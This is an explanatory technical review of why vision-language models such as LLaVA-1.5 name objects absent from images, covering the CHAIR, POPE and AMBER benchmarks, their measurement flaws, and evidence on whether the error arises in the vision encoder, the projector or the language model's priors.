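# Why vision-language models describe objects that are not in the image

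## How vision-language models work and how object hallucination is measured

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text, such as a caption or an answer to a question. Most join a vision encoder, which turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), to a language model, which produces the text. These models describe ordinary photographs fluently, but they also name objects that are not there, such as a fork beside a plate or a car in an empty street. Researchers call this object hallucination. The term covers both naming an absent object in a description and answering yes when a user asks whether the object is there.

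The proposed causes arise at different stages of the model. The vision encoder may lose or distort information, the language model may favour the word that usually comes next regardless of the image, or the image may have less influence as the answer gets longer. To test any of these explanations, researchers need access to the model's intermediate vectors and a reliable count of the errors. They have access to the vectors, at least for open models, but the error counts are less reliable than the published scores suggest.

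### From image to word

Much of this research examines the internals of LLaVA-1.5, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. Its vision encoder is a version of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. The encoder divides a 336 × 336 pixel image into 24 × 24 = 576 square patches, each 14 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a vector. The encoder's layers then mix information between patches, so the vector for a dog's ear can also carry information about the rest of the dog.

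A projector, here a small two-layer network, turns these vectors into image tokens by mapping them into the space the language model uses for words. According to *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024), the model joins the image tokens to the tokens of the user's instruction (words or pieces of words) and feeds the whole sequence to Vicuna, a chat model built on Meta's Llama 2. Vicuna then writes the answer one token at a time. The smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, with seven billion parameters, has 24 layers in its encoder and 32 in its language model, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026).

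Inside the language model, every position in the sequence has a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes two kinds of contribution from this vector and adds them back to it. Attention moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network processes each position separately. Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can remove or replace one and leave the others in place.

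Attention runs in parallel units called heads, 32 per layer in the seven-billion model. At each position a head multiplies the incoming vector by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that position t gives to an earlier position j, and the head's output at t, are

a(t, j) = exp(q_t · k_j / √d) / Σ_{i ≤ t} exp(q_t · k_i / √d)

output(t) = Σ_{j ≤ t} a(t, j) v_j

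where d is the length of the query and key vectors. A last matrix maps the output back to the width of the residual stream. The weights at one position sum to 1, so a head that puts 0.15 in total on the 576 image tokens has an image attention share of 15%. The weight fixes how much of v_j enters the sum. It leaves open what v_j contains and whether later layers make any use of it, a gap that matters for every argument from attention maps.

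After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. If "fork" has probability 0.6, "napkin" 0.25 and "spoon" 0.15, greedy decoding always picks "fork" and sampling picks it 60% of the time on average. The model then adds the chosen token to the sequence and uses it as input for every later token, even if the image contains no fork.

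Some designs keep the image out of the text sequence. Flamingo, which DeepMind published in 2022, inserts cross-attention layers between the layers of a language model. In these layers, the queries come from the text and the keys and values come only from image features, so the attention weights on the image always sum to 1. A learned gate sets how much of the result enters the residual stream. In a LLaVA-type model, the weights on image tokens and words together sum to 1, so the image's share can shrink. Findings that it does shrink don't apply directly to cross-attention layers, where that share is fixed.

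### Three research tools

The logit lens applies the model's final normalization and output matrix to a vector from an earlier layer to get word scores at that layer. If the vector at the position before "fork" gives that word 2% at layer 20 and 55% at layer 28, the layers in between moved the prediction towards "fork". The lens also works on image tokens. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector that scores an object by how well the lens predicts its name from the image patches alone. *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026), a method for checking objects while the model writes, uses the entropy of the intermediate word scores as a sign of uncertainty. Readings from early layers are approximate because training fits the output matrix only to the last layer's vectors.

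Activation patching uses two runs of the model with the same prompt, for example on two photographs of the same table, one with a fork and one without. The researcher stores the output of one attention head from the run with the fork and inserts it into the run without the fork. If the logit of "fork" is 5 in the first run and 1 in the second, and the insertion raises it from 1 to 3, that head's output is enough to restore half the difference. This is causal evidence, but only for one pair of inputs, and the effect of patching several heads together may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

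A steering vector is a direction in activation space. One way to compute it is to average the activations at some layer over mentions of real objects and subtract the average over mentions of hallucinated ones. During generation, replacing the activation h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α sets its strength, pushes the activations towards those for real objects. If the model then hallucinated less, that would show that the direction affects the output. Steering may also shorten captions or make the model omit real objects, and a researcher could miss these effects, depending on the measure used.

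### CHAIR, POPE and AMBER

The oldest measure still in general use comes from Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, who also compared visual misclassification with language priors as causes. CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) works on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 classes of object. A script splits the caption into words, maps synonyms to classes ("player" becomes "person") and looks each class up in a list of what the image contains. It gives two numbers:

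CHAIRi = hallucinated object mentions / all object mentions

CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

POPE replaces the caption with direct questions. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) took 500 COCO images and asked six questions about each, of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Three questions are about objects that are present and three are about objects that are absent. The random split picks the absent objects at random, the popular split picks the most frequent objects in the dataset, and the adversarial split picks those that most often appear together with the objects in the image. Li and colleagues also built questions for two more image collections, A-OKVQA and GQA. Across all three collections, the benchmark has 27,000 questions, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with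 Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025).

POPE's main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of yes answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that get a yes). Half the correct answers are yes, so a model that answers yes to everything scores 66.7. Several early models did little better. The original LLaVA answered yes to 99% of the adversarial questions and scored 67.0. In tests by Liu and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 87.3 on the random split, 86.1 on the popular split and 84.2 on the adversarial split.

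A model's yes-or-no answer about an object may not match what it writes in a caption. Li and colleagues asked MiniGPT-4 about 1,034 objects from its own captions, and it answered yes for 961 of them, but that count combines real and hallucinated objects. Wang and Lai looked only at hallucinated objects, using LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer open model from Alibaba. When asked about each object separately, the models answered no for 44–62% of the objects they had hallucinated. A model that improves on POPE will therefore not necessarily hallucinate less in its captions.

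*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers both formats with 1,004 images and 337 kinds of object. For descriptions, it reports CHAIR (calculated like CHAIRi), Hal (the share of descriptions with any hallucinated object), Cover (the share of annotated objects that the description names) and Cog (the share of mentioned objects that annotators had listed as absent but likely to be hallucinated). Cover is a useful addition because a model that says almost nothing gets an excellent CHAIR score but a low Cover score.

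AMBER's questions also separate three kinds of error. A model makes an object error when it says there is a dog that is not there, an attribute error when it gets the dog's colour, number or action wrong, and a relation error when it is wrong about how two things are related, which AMBER limits to whether they touch. LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered no to 71.5% of the questions about absent objects, but only to 51.0% of the false attribute questions and 60.2% of the false relation questions. GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 model, scored 89.6%, 90.6% and 90.3% on the same three sets. The differences between the kinds of error therefore vary by model, and an explanation of object hallucination may not extend to attribute and relation errors.

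### The effect of caption length

CHAIRs depends on how much a model writes. Suppose each object mention has a 5% chance of being a hallucination, independently of the others. The probability that a caption with n mentions contains at least one error is then 1 − 0.95^n, which is 18.5% for 4 mentions and 46% for 12. CHAIRi stays at 5% for both. An intervention that only shortens captions will therefore lower CHAIRs without making each mention more accurate.

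In real captions, the error rate per mention also tends to rise with length. Li and colleagues gave LLaVA two prompts with nearly the same meaning, one asking for a short caption and one for a brief description. Average length rose from 64 to 91 words and CHAIRs from 32.7 to 62.7. By the formula, CHAIRs would have risen only to about 43 if mentions had grown in proportion to words and nothing else had changed. The rest of the increase reflects a higher error rate per mention, and CHAIRi rose from 10.5 to 18.8. Chen and colleagues also find that hallucinated objects tend to come late in a caption, so token position alone predicts them fairly well.

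The simple formula also assumes that hallucinations occur independently. In 500 LLaVA-1.5-7B captions, Wang and Lai counted 1,663 objects at first mention, 431 of them hallucinated. If these errors were independent and the captions were of equal length, about 63% of captions would contain at least one. The measured share (CHAIRs) was 50.0%, so the errors are more concentrated in some captions than the formula predicts.

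Longer answers also mention more of the objects that are in the image. When Wang and colleagues cut responses off at different points, both Hal and Cover rose with length. A recent comparison on AMBER shows the same trade-off. Qwen3-VL-8B writes three times as much as LLaVA-1.5-7B and names 74.5% of the annotated objects, against 51.7% for LLaVA. The two models hallucinate about equally as measured by CHAIR (7.6 for Qwen and 7.7 for LLaVA), but 60.1% of Qwen's descriptions contain an error, against 36.0% of LLaVA's.

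Protocols differ in maximum caption length. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) stops captions at 140 tokens, while *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) allows 512. CHAIRs values from the two settings are not comparable, even for the same model and images.

### Faults in the counting and the labels

CHAIR matches words without regard to context. It counts the colour "orange" as a fruit, "seated" as a chair (after reducing it to "seat"), and "no dog" as a dog. Wang and Lai attribute 9 of the 431 hallucinations counted for LLaVA-1.5-7B to such errors, and 127 of the 440 counted for Qwen3-VL-8B. When captions contain few real errors, the official score mostly reflects these miscounts. After Wang and Lai's method had removed most of the real errors from Qwen3-VL-8B's captions, 123 of the remaining 137 counted hallucinations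 were miscounts.

Missing annotations also inflate the measured hallucination rate. COCO's annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, and caption writers leave out many objects. Rohrbach and colleagues therefore combined the outlines with human captions of the same image, and found that using either source alone inflates the rate.

POPE takes its answers from COCO's annotations and inherits their errors. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 images. Of the official yes answers, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous. For example, a scooter had been counted as a motorcycle, and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. Of the official no answers, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous, often because COCO's annotators had missed a person in the background. Because more of the yes answers are wrong, POPE penalizes models that correctly answer no. On the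 corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth of 17 models by average F1, and Ovis2-4B rose from third to first.

These label errors affect the scores of strong models most, because those models make few real mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026), a method for choosing which part of an image to examine, gave 234 single-view answers that POPE marked as wrong. With corrected labels, 137 of them are right, 41 are dropped as ambiguous, and 56 are still wrong. Bad labels can easily produce a difference of one or two points between two decoding methods on POPE.

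The measures also wrongly treat every mention of an object as a claim that it is in the image. A caption that describes "a bench for people to sit on" does not claim that anyone is there. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, call such mentions non-assertive and distinguish four kinds: purpose (the bench), depiction (a painting of a ship), negation (no cars are visible) and hedging (possibly a remote control). They used GPT-4o to label how captions from five open models use each object word. Two human annotators rechecked 250 mentions and agreed with its labels about 91% of the time.

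Non-assertive mentions are 1.3% of LLaVA-1.5's object mentions and 4–5% of those from four newer models. CHAIR counts about half of them as hallucinations. Because the newer models make fewer real errors, these mentions make up a larger share of their CHAIR-counted hallucinations, which Hsu and colleagues estimate at 28–37%, compared with about 2% for LLaVA-1.5. A method could therefore improve its CHAIR score by making a model hedge less, which is close to the opposite of the intended effect. Hedges are a borderline case, though, since "possibly a bird" can be read as a weak claim.

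### Rates for current models

*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that no single measure of faithfulness has become standard. Wang and Lai's figures have an advantage among recent ones because they report caption length and subtract the known miscounts. The figures cover 500 COCO images, with greedy decoding and at most 512 tokens.

| Model | Mean tokens per caption | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | CHAIRs without miscounts | CHAIRi without miscounts |
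|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 118 | 50.0 | 14.0 | 49.4 | 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 188 | 34.4 | 7.6 | 26.6 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 402 | 57.8 | 9.5 | 46.0 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 437 | 58.0 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 8.6 |

Qwen3-VL-8B, the newest of the four models, has the worst CHAIRs but a clearly better CHAIRi than LLaVA-1.5. CHAIRi favors long captions because the official script counts every occurrence of an object word, so repeated mentions of the same real dog lower the hallucinated share. When each object is counted once per image, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B name almost the same number of real objects (1,232 and 1,212) and hallucinated ones (431 and 440). Removing the miscounts reduces the hallucinated objects to 422 and 313. Qwen3-VL-8B therefore makes about a quarter fewer errors, a smaller improvement than corrected CHAIRi shows, where its score is nearly half that of LLaVA-1.5-7B.

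Hsu and colleagues find a much wider gap between older and newer models. Of the mentions that assert an object is present, they count 28.2% as hallucinated for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 6.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 7.0% for InternVL3-8B and 5.7% for LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B. They stop captions at 128 tokens, use a smaller vocabulary and judge presence by COCO's object labels alone, so their percentages are not directly comparable with CHAIRi.

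Both comparisons leave out closed models. GPT-4V had a CHAIR of 4.6 and a Hal of 30.7 on AMBER in 2023, but it is several generations old. *HalluCXR* (2026) reports hallucination rates for two newer closed models, 71.1% for GPT-5.1 and 71.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Those figures come from chest X-rays, where the errors concern medical findings, so they can't be used to estimate how often either model describes absent objects in everyday photos.

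## Whether the error starts in the vision encoder, the projector or the language model

Rohrbach and colleagues asked this question in 2018 about captioning models much simpler than today's. In these models, an image classification network supplied the visual features, and an LSTM, a recurrent network that produces one word at a time, wrote the caption. The researchers compared the wrong object words with the predictions of a classifier that used only the image features and a language model that used only the previous words. A word's image consistency is P(w | I), the probability the classifier gives to word w for image I. Its language consistency is 1/R(w), where R(w) is the word's rank among the language model's predictions for the next word, so the top prediction scores 1 and the fourth scores 0.25.

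In one example, the caption was "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but the image had no fork. The classifier predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the language model's top prediction for the last word was "fork".

Rohrbach and colleagues then removed components from one captioning model, one at a time, and scored the five resulting versions. The more a version hallucinated, the closer its errors were to the language model's guesses rather than the classifier's. The largest jump in hallucination, however, came from a change on the visual side. CHAIRs rose from 14.2 to 25.7 when the model lost its map of features by location and received only pooled features for the whole image. With less visual information, the model relied more on which words were likely. An error can therefore resemble a language model's guess and still begin with poor visual input, so later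 researchers tested the components separately.

### What each answer predicts

The usual way to locate the error is with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something about the image, such as whether it contains a fork, from a model's internal vectors. If the vision encoder loses the information, a probe on its output should fail on the images where the model hallucinates. If the projector loses it, a probe should succeed before the projector and fail after it. If the error starts in the language model, a probe should succeed on the image tokens, and perhaps on vectors deep inside the language model, even though the answer is wrong. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with probe results at all three places.

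Locating the error requires measuring the probe's accuracy on the images the model gets wrong, not just its average accuracy. If the probe and the model are each right on 90% of images, they could fail on the same images, which would point to the encoder, or on entirely different ones, which would rule it out.

### Two tests of CLIP

In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder without the language model, using the questions from POPE's random split on which LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated. They turned each question into "A photo of a [object]", encoded the sentence with CLIP's own text encoder, and measured the cosine similarity between the sentence and image vectors. CLIP classified objects as present or absent with 83.01% accuracy, 83.71% precision and 98.33% recall. Ren and colleagues conclude that the encoder can detect the objects and that the language model's priors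 are mainly responsible for the hallucinations.

The scores support a weaker conclusion. They are good evidence that CLIP registers objects LLaVA misses, though a lenient cut-off would also produce high recall. They are almost no evidence that CLIP registers the absence of objects LLaVA hallucinates. With yes as the positive class, as in POPE, the three scores are consistent only if the object was present in about 82% of the questions. Most of the selected errors were therefore misses, where LLaVA answered no about an object that was there. Always answering yes would have scored about 82%, nearly the same as CLIP. In the remaining questions, LLaVA had hallucinated an absent object, and CLIP correctly rejected it only about 15% of the time.

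A second study supports this reading of the sample. *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 87.42% accuracy and an F1 of 86.36 for LLaVA-7B on the random split. Since the correct answer is yes for half the questions, those scores imply that in about 81% of its errors the model answered no when the object was present.

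Jing and colleagues also tested CLIP and reached the opposite conclusion. For each image, they wrote two sentences of the form "There is a dog in the image", one naming an object in the image and one naming an object not in it, and measured how accurately CLIP matched text to image. In a separate test, shown in the last row of the table, they gave LLaVA's language model a list of the objects instead of the image.

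| Accuracy (%) | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, matching sentences to images | 83.33 | 87.30 | 86.00 |
| LLaVA-7B | 87.42 | 86.63 | 85.13 |
| LLaVA-13B | 91.33 | 88.33 | 84.33 |
| LLaVA-7B's language model with an object list | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.67 |

Jing and colleagues take the 83.33% as a sign that hallucination is already present in the encoder. LLaVA-13B scores 91.33% with the same encoder, and they suggest that its training partly corrects CLIP's errors. On the adversarial split, however, CLIP scores higher than both LLaVA models.

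The 83% in each study measures something different. Ren and colleagues used only questions that LLaVA got wrong, most of them about present objects, while Jing and colleagues tested each image with one present and one absent object. A lenient cut-off on the similarity score does well on the first set and badly on the second. If present and absent objects counted equally, CLIP's rates in the *NoLan* test would average about 57%. The format matters too, because judging a single sentence requires a cut-off, but ranking a true sentence above a false one doesn't.

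Both studies also test CLIP with a similarity score, which may miss information that LLaVA can use. The score depends on CLIP's text encoder, which LLaVA doesn't use, and on one vector for the whole image, whereas LLaVA receives a vector for each patch. Nothing after the encoder can add information about the image, so when LLaVA outperforms CLIP, either the patch vectors contain something the score misses or LLaVA is guessing well. Guessing would help most on the random split, where many of the absent objects don't suit the scene, and could hurt on the adversarial split, where they do. LLaVA-13B's results fit this pattern. It leads CLIP by 8 points on the random split and 1 point on the intermediate split, and trails by 1.7 on the adversarial split. But CLIP does worst on the random split, where absent objects should be easiest to reject, so the pattern may be partly noise.

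Other work confirms that the choice of readout affects how well CLIP appears to perform. *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models* (2024) introduced OHD-Caps, a benchmark on which CLIP must score a correct caption above versions with objects inserted or deleted. *Do Vision Encoders Truly Explain Object Hallucination?* (2025) improved CLIP's results on it by up to 39.6% without training, by parsing the caption and computing a finer-grained score. CLIP still did much worse than CLIP models trained for the task, so the readout accounts for some of the failure but perhaps not all of it. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar result for matching colours to shapes. With the encoder unchanged, a readout that selected the relevant patches recovered the pairings, while averaging over all patches did poorly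 in cluttered images.

In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) tested whether the language model makes up for a weak encoder. In three models built on CLIP, they blocked parts of self-attention so that the visual vectors carried less context from the rest of the image. The language model largely recovered the lost performance. CLIP's matching score is therefore a poor guide to what a full model can get from CLIP's patch vectors.

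### Evidence that the encoder contributes

*SHIELD* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that the error starts in the vision encoder, based on LLaVA-1.5's behaviour on POPE. Errors were more common when one image token's vector was much longer than average, which the paper interprets as the encoder overemphasizing frequent visual patterns. Given random noise instead of an image, LLaVA still often answered yes when asked whether cars, chairs or tables were present. Small changes to the image, designed to mislead the encoder, also sharply lowered LLaVA's F1 score.

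None of these results isolates the encoder, because Huang and colleagues measured LLaVA's final answers. A language model that tends to answer yes about common objects would also report chairs in noise. The perturbations show that a corrupted encoder output is enough to cause errors, but ordinary photographs don't contain these perturbations.

*SHIELD* is also a method for reducing hallucination, and its separate steps are more informative. Huang and colleagues first change the decoding by comparing the model's scores for the real image with its scores for a perturbed one. They then change the image tokens. One step gives more weight to tokens that match a draft caption, using x′ = x + x ⊙ W, where W holds a weight between 0 and 1 for each token. Another subtracts the encoder's average output for 32 noise images, to remove whatever the encoder produces regardless of the input.

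For LLaVA-1.5, CHAIRs fell from 48.8 to 46.4 with the decoding changes, to 40.4 after reweighting the image tokens, and to 36.6 after subtracting the noise average. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came with the changes to the image tokens. On AMBER, the share of annotated objects that the captions named rose from 41.3% to 46.1%, so the improvement was not just a result of naming fewer objects. However, LLaVA itself writes the draft caption, so reweighting also brings the language model's output into the image tokens.

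In *On Epistemic Uncertainty of Visual Tokens for Object Hallucinations*, Seo, Kang and colleagues (2025) give cleaner evidence, because they changed only the encoder. They ran it repeatedly on the same image with random units switched off, and recorded how much each patch's vector varied from run to run. Images with a larger number of highly variable tokens had higher CHAIR scores. The full measurement takes 1,000 passes, so they replaced it with 100 steps of an adversarial perturbation, which picks out similar tokens. CHAIRs and CHAIRi both fell when they masked those tokens in the encoder's middle layers, so that other patches could not draw on them. Zeroing image tokens after the encoder is a different intervention, because it changes the language model's input directly.

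These experiments show that a better encoder output reduces hallucination, but not that the encoder caused the errors. Suppose a model is asked whether there is a fork in an image that has none, and it answers yes whenever the sum of a language contribution and an image contribution is positive. If the language model contributes +1.0 and the image −0.8, the model wrongly answers yes. Strengthening the image contribution to −1.2 corrects the answer, but so does reducing the language contribution to +0.6. Likewise, reducing hallucination with a language-side method doesn't show that the language model caused it.

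### The projector and the shared space

Jing and colleagues tested the projector by training linear classifiers on LLaVA-13B's image features before and after it. Accuracy fell from 96.27% to 96.15% on CIFAR-10, from 81.78% to 81.02% on CIFAR-100 and from 71.97% to 70.83% on ImageNet, three standard image classification datasets. They express the comparison in terms of V-information, the amount that a given family of classifiers V can extract about a label Y from a representation Φ(X):

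I_V(Φ(X) → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Φ(X))

Here H_V(Y) is the uncertainty about the label without the image, and H_V(Y | Φ(X)) is the lowest average prediction error, measured as −log probability, that any classifier in V can reach with the representation. The amount of information depends on which classifiers V contains, so a linear classifier and a 32-layer language model may get different amounts from the same vectors.

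The losses are small, but naming the main subject of a picture is an easy task, and a projector that keeps enough information for it may still lose a small fork at the edge of a table. The result also may not hold for other projector designs. LLaVA's projector keeps one token per patch, while Qwen2.5-VL's merges four neighbouring patches into one and Idefics2's compresses any image into a fixed number of tokens. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) compares all three more finely by checking whether images keep the same nearest neighbours after projection and how well the original patch vectors can be reconstructed.

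*From Pixels to Tokens* (2024) attributes the errors of another model, MiniGPT-v2, to its projector, because the encoder's features were accurate on POPE but the final answers were not. A faulty language model would explain that result equally well.

A projector could also keep the information but put it in a form the language model handles badly. Jing and colleagues found cosine similarities of only 0.03 to 0.06 between projected image features and the embeddings of their captions, and suggest that this poor alignment is a cause of hallucination. But LLaVA answers most POPE questions correctly despite this, and Jing and colleagues did not check whether similarity was lower for images where its answers were wrong.

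Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, argue almost the reverse, that image tokens are too closely aligned with text. They computed the principal components of the token embeddings of many captions, which are the directions along which the embeddings vary most. At each layer of the language model, they then measured how much of an image token's length lies within the space these directions span. The share was high in the early and middle layers but dropped when they left out the top components. Those components were nearly the same for every caption dataset. They believe the top components carry general statistics of language and obscure the visual detail.

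The two findings can both be true. An image token can lie entirely within the space that text occupies and still be perpendicular to its own caption, just as two arrows on the same sheet of paper can be.

To test their idea, Saini and colleagues removed the top components from the image tokens:

v_debiased = v − Σ_{i=1}^{k} ((v − m) · k_i) k_i

where v is the image token, m the mean of the text embeddings and k_i the i-th component. Linear probes for COCO's 80 object classes then did better at every layer of the language model. That is weaker support than it looks. Removing directions from a vector can't add information to it, and at the layer where the removal takes place, an ideal linear probe could have ignored those directions anyway. The gain there must reflect the limits of the particular probe. In later layers it could be real, if the language model processes the altered tokens differently.

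The effect on output is stronger evidence. In photographs with a dining table but without the people, cups or bottles that often accompany one, removing the components cut hallucinations of those objects by more than half on average. The effect was smaller in general captions, where CHAIRs fell from 52.8 to 45.6 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 35.2 to 29.8 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. LLaVA also named slightly fewer of the objects that were present (recall fell from 77.9 to 75.1), while Qwen's recall held steady. The form in which the image reaches the language model evidently matters, but we can't tell from these results whether the projector or the language model's early layers should have handled it differently. Saini and colleagues also note that the linguistic bias may not fit neatly into a linear subspace.

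### Evidence that the language model leaves information unused

In the last row of the table above, the language model was given a complete list of objects as text and answered almost every POPE question correctly. Jing and colleagues infer that the main fault lies in the encoder or projector. But a list turns the task into looking up a word. The result shows that the language model can use explicit text, but not how well it uses 576 image tokens in which the evidence for a fork may be faint. Even explicit text did not always help. On questions about relations between objects, LLaVA-7B's language model scored 63.2% with the facts written out, below the 67.57% the full model reached with the image.

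Ren and colleagues examined the language model's role by comparing LLaVA-1.5-7B's output probabilities with and without the image. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence of the with-image distribution from the text-only one averaged 1.20 for correct answers and 0.46 for hallucinated ones, so the image changed the output less, on average, when the model was wrong. Ren and colleagues concluded that the language prior dominates in these cases, but an encoder that supplied weak evidence would produce the same pattern. If this sample resembles the one in their CLIP test, most of its errors are also misses.

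The most direct evidence of unused information comes from tasks other than object hallucination. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models on tasks such as judging depth and matching points between images. The full models did far worse than their own vision encoders, often scoring close to chance. The paper reports that probes on the visual representations at every layer were about as accurate as the encoder, so the information was still present. Fine-tuning the language model improved results more than fine-tuning the encoder or the projector. These tasks depend on geometry that is hard to put into words, and a language model may well handle "is there a chair?" better.

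### Decodable information and several origins

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use in its answer. Suppose a vector has two components, (x₁, x₂), where x₂ is 1 if there is a fork and 0 if there isn't, and the later layers compute the logit for "fork" as 3x₁. A probe can read x₂ perfectly, but the model's output doesn't depend on it. Real models have thousands of dimensions, and each attention head and feed-forward network responds to only some directions. The probe is also trained on labelled examples for one narrow question, an advantage the model lacks. A linear probe can also miss information that a more flexible method could extract.

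To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to intervene, for example by changing x₂ and checking whether the answer changes. Activation patching does this with real activations, and researchers have applied it layer by layer. A stronger prior can still outweigh information that influences the answer, as in the fork example with contributions of +1.0 and −0.8.

The error may also start in different places in different cases. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced individual errors through two Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The images showed a familiar thing with an unusual number of parts, and the models often answered with the usual number. The researchers trained a probe at every layer to predict the count from the vector at the last position of the prompt. In many such errors, a reliable probe at some middle layer assigned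 the true count a probability above 50% before the usual count became more probable. This happened in 49.8% of such errors in the smaller model and 62.5% in the larger one.

In those cases the true count had reached the language model. In the others, the encoder may have missed the extra part, the projector may have blurred it, or the count may have been present in a form the probe couldn't decode. Counting isn't object detection, so the proportions may not hold for hallucinated forks and chairs. But a single benchmark score would not distinguish these errors, and a method that fixes one group could leave the other unchanged.

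## How language priors override the image

A language prior is what a model would be likely to say given only the text. Researchers often explain object hallucination as the prior outweighing the image. For example, a model may mention a fork beside a plate because the two usually appear together, even when the image shows no fork. The same explanation applies to the counting study, where the two Qwen models often represented the right number at a middle layer but still answered with the usual one. Whether the prior determines the answer depends on how strong it is and how strong the evidence against it is in the image.

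### Measuring the prior and the image's contribution

For a possible next word y, the prior is p(y | text), the probability the model gives the word when it has the prompt and the caption so far but no image. The image's contribution is the change in log probability once the model also has the image:

contribution(y) = log p(y | image, text) − log p(y | text)

Suppose a photograph shows a table with plates, a knife and a napkin but no fork, and the caption so far reads "a table set with plates, a knife and a". The model's probabilities might be:

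| Next word | Text alone | With the image | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| fork | 0.800 | 0.571 | −0.34 |
| napkin | 0.100 | 0.286 | +1.05 |
| all others | 0.100 | 0.143 | +0.36 |

The image makes "fork" less likely and "napkin" more likely, cutting the odds of "fork" over "napkin" from 8:1 to 2:1. Greedy decoding still picks "fork" because the image shifts the odds by a factor of 4, and changing the word would take a factor of more than 8.

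The same error can occur when the image evidence doesn't oppose the prior. If the encoder picks up almost nothing from that part of the table, the contributions are close to zero and the prior alone determines the output. If the encoder mistakes a spoon for a fork, the contribution to "fork" is positive, and the visual input itself causes the error. The divergence that Ren and colleagues measured (0.16 in this example) is the average contribution, weighted by the with-image probabilities. Their method suppresses the prior during decoding.

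### Where priors come from

Part of the prior comes from ordinary text. Before the language model is trained on images, it has already learned that forks go with knives. Training on captions then adds more associations. If most captions that mention a plate also mention a fork, a model can lower its training loss by writing "fork" after "plate" without using the image. Training doesn't remove this tendency because the guess is usually right.

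An early statistical study of these associations came from Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, who compared captions and objects on three scores. The co-occurrence score of a caption is

CoScore = Σ_h Σ_{o ≠ h} |S(h) ∩ S(o)| / (|S(h)| + |S(o)|)

where h runs over the hallucinated objects in the caption, o over all its other objects, and S(o) is the set of descriptions that mention o. If 1,000 descriptions mention a fork, 1,500 mention a plate and 500 mention both, the pair adds 500/2,500 = 0.2. Captions with hallucinations tended to score higher than captions without. Taken literally, though, the formula gives zero to any caption without hallucinated objects, and it grows with the number of objects in the caption, so some of that gap is built in.

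The uncertainty score of an object is −log p(object | image, text so far). Hallucinated objects mostly fell in the uncertain range. This is consistent with a strong language prior, because the image can lower a word's probability without changing the model's choice. The word is then less certain than one that both the prior and the image support. In the table example, the image raises the uncertainty of "fork" from 0.22 to 0.56, but "fork" is still the most likely word.

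The third score is an object's position in the caption divided by the caption's length. Hallucinated objects clustered late in the caption, as Chen and colleagues also found. Zhou and colleagues suggest that earlier mistakes and growing uncertainty cause these later errors.

They also analysed a simplified linear model with two objects that often appear together, such as grass and sky. The model scores the second object by adding the evidence for both, so a clear view of grass makes "sky" more likely. They prove that training on data where the two appear together less often lowers the error on the second object. However, the proof assumes that the first object's score carries over to the second, which is close to what one would want to prove.

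All of the measured relationships are correlations. The correlation with co-occurrence also doesn't show that the language model is responsible, because CLIP learned from captioned pictures too and may associate plates with forks. Zhou and colleagues used the three factors to train a second model that rewrites captions. It reduced hallucination in six open models, but that result doesn't establish what caused the hallucination.

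### Answers without an image

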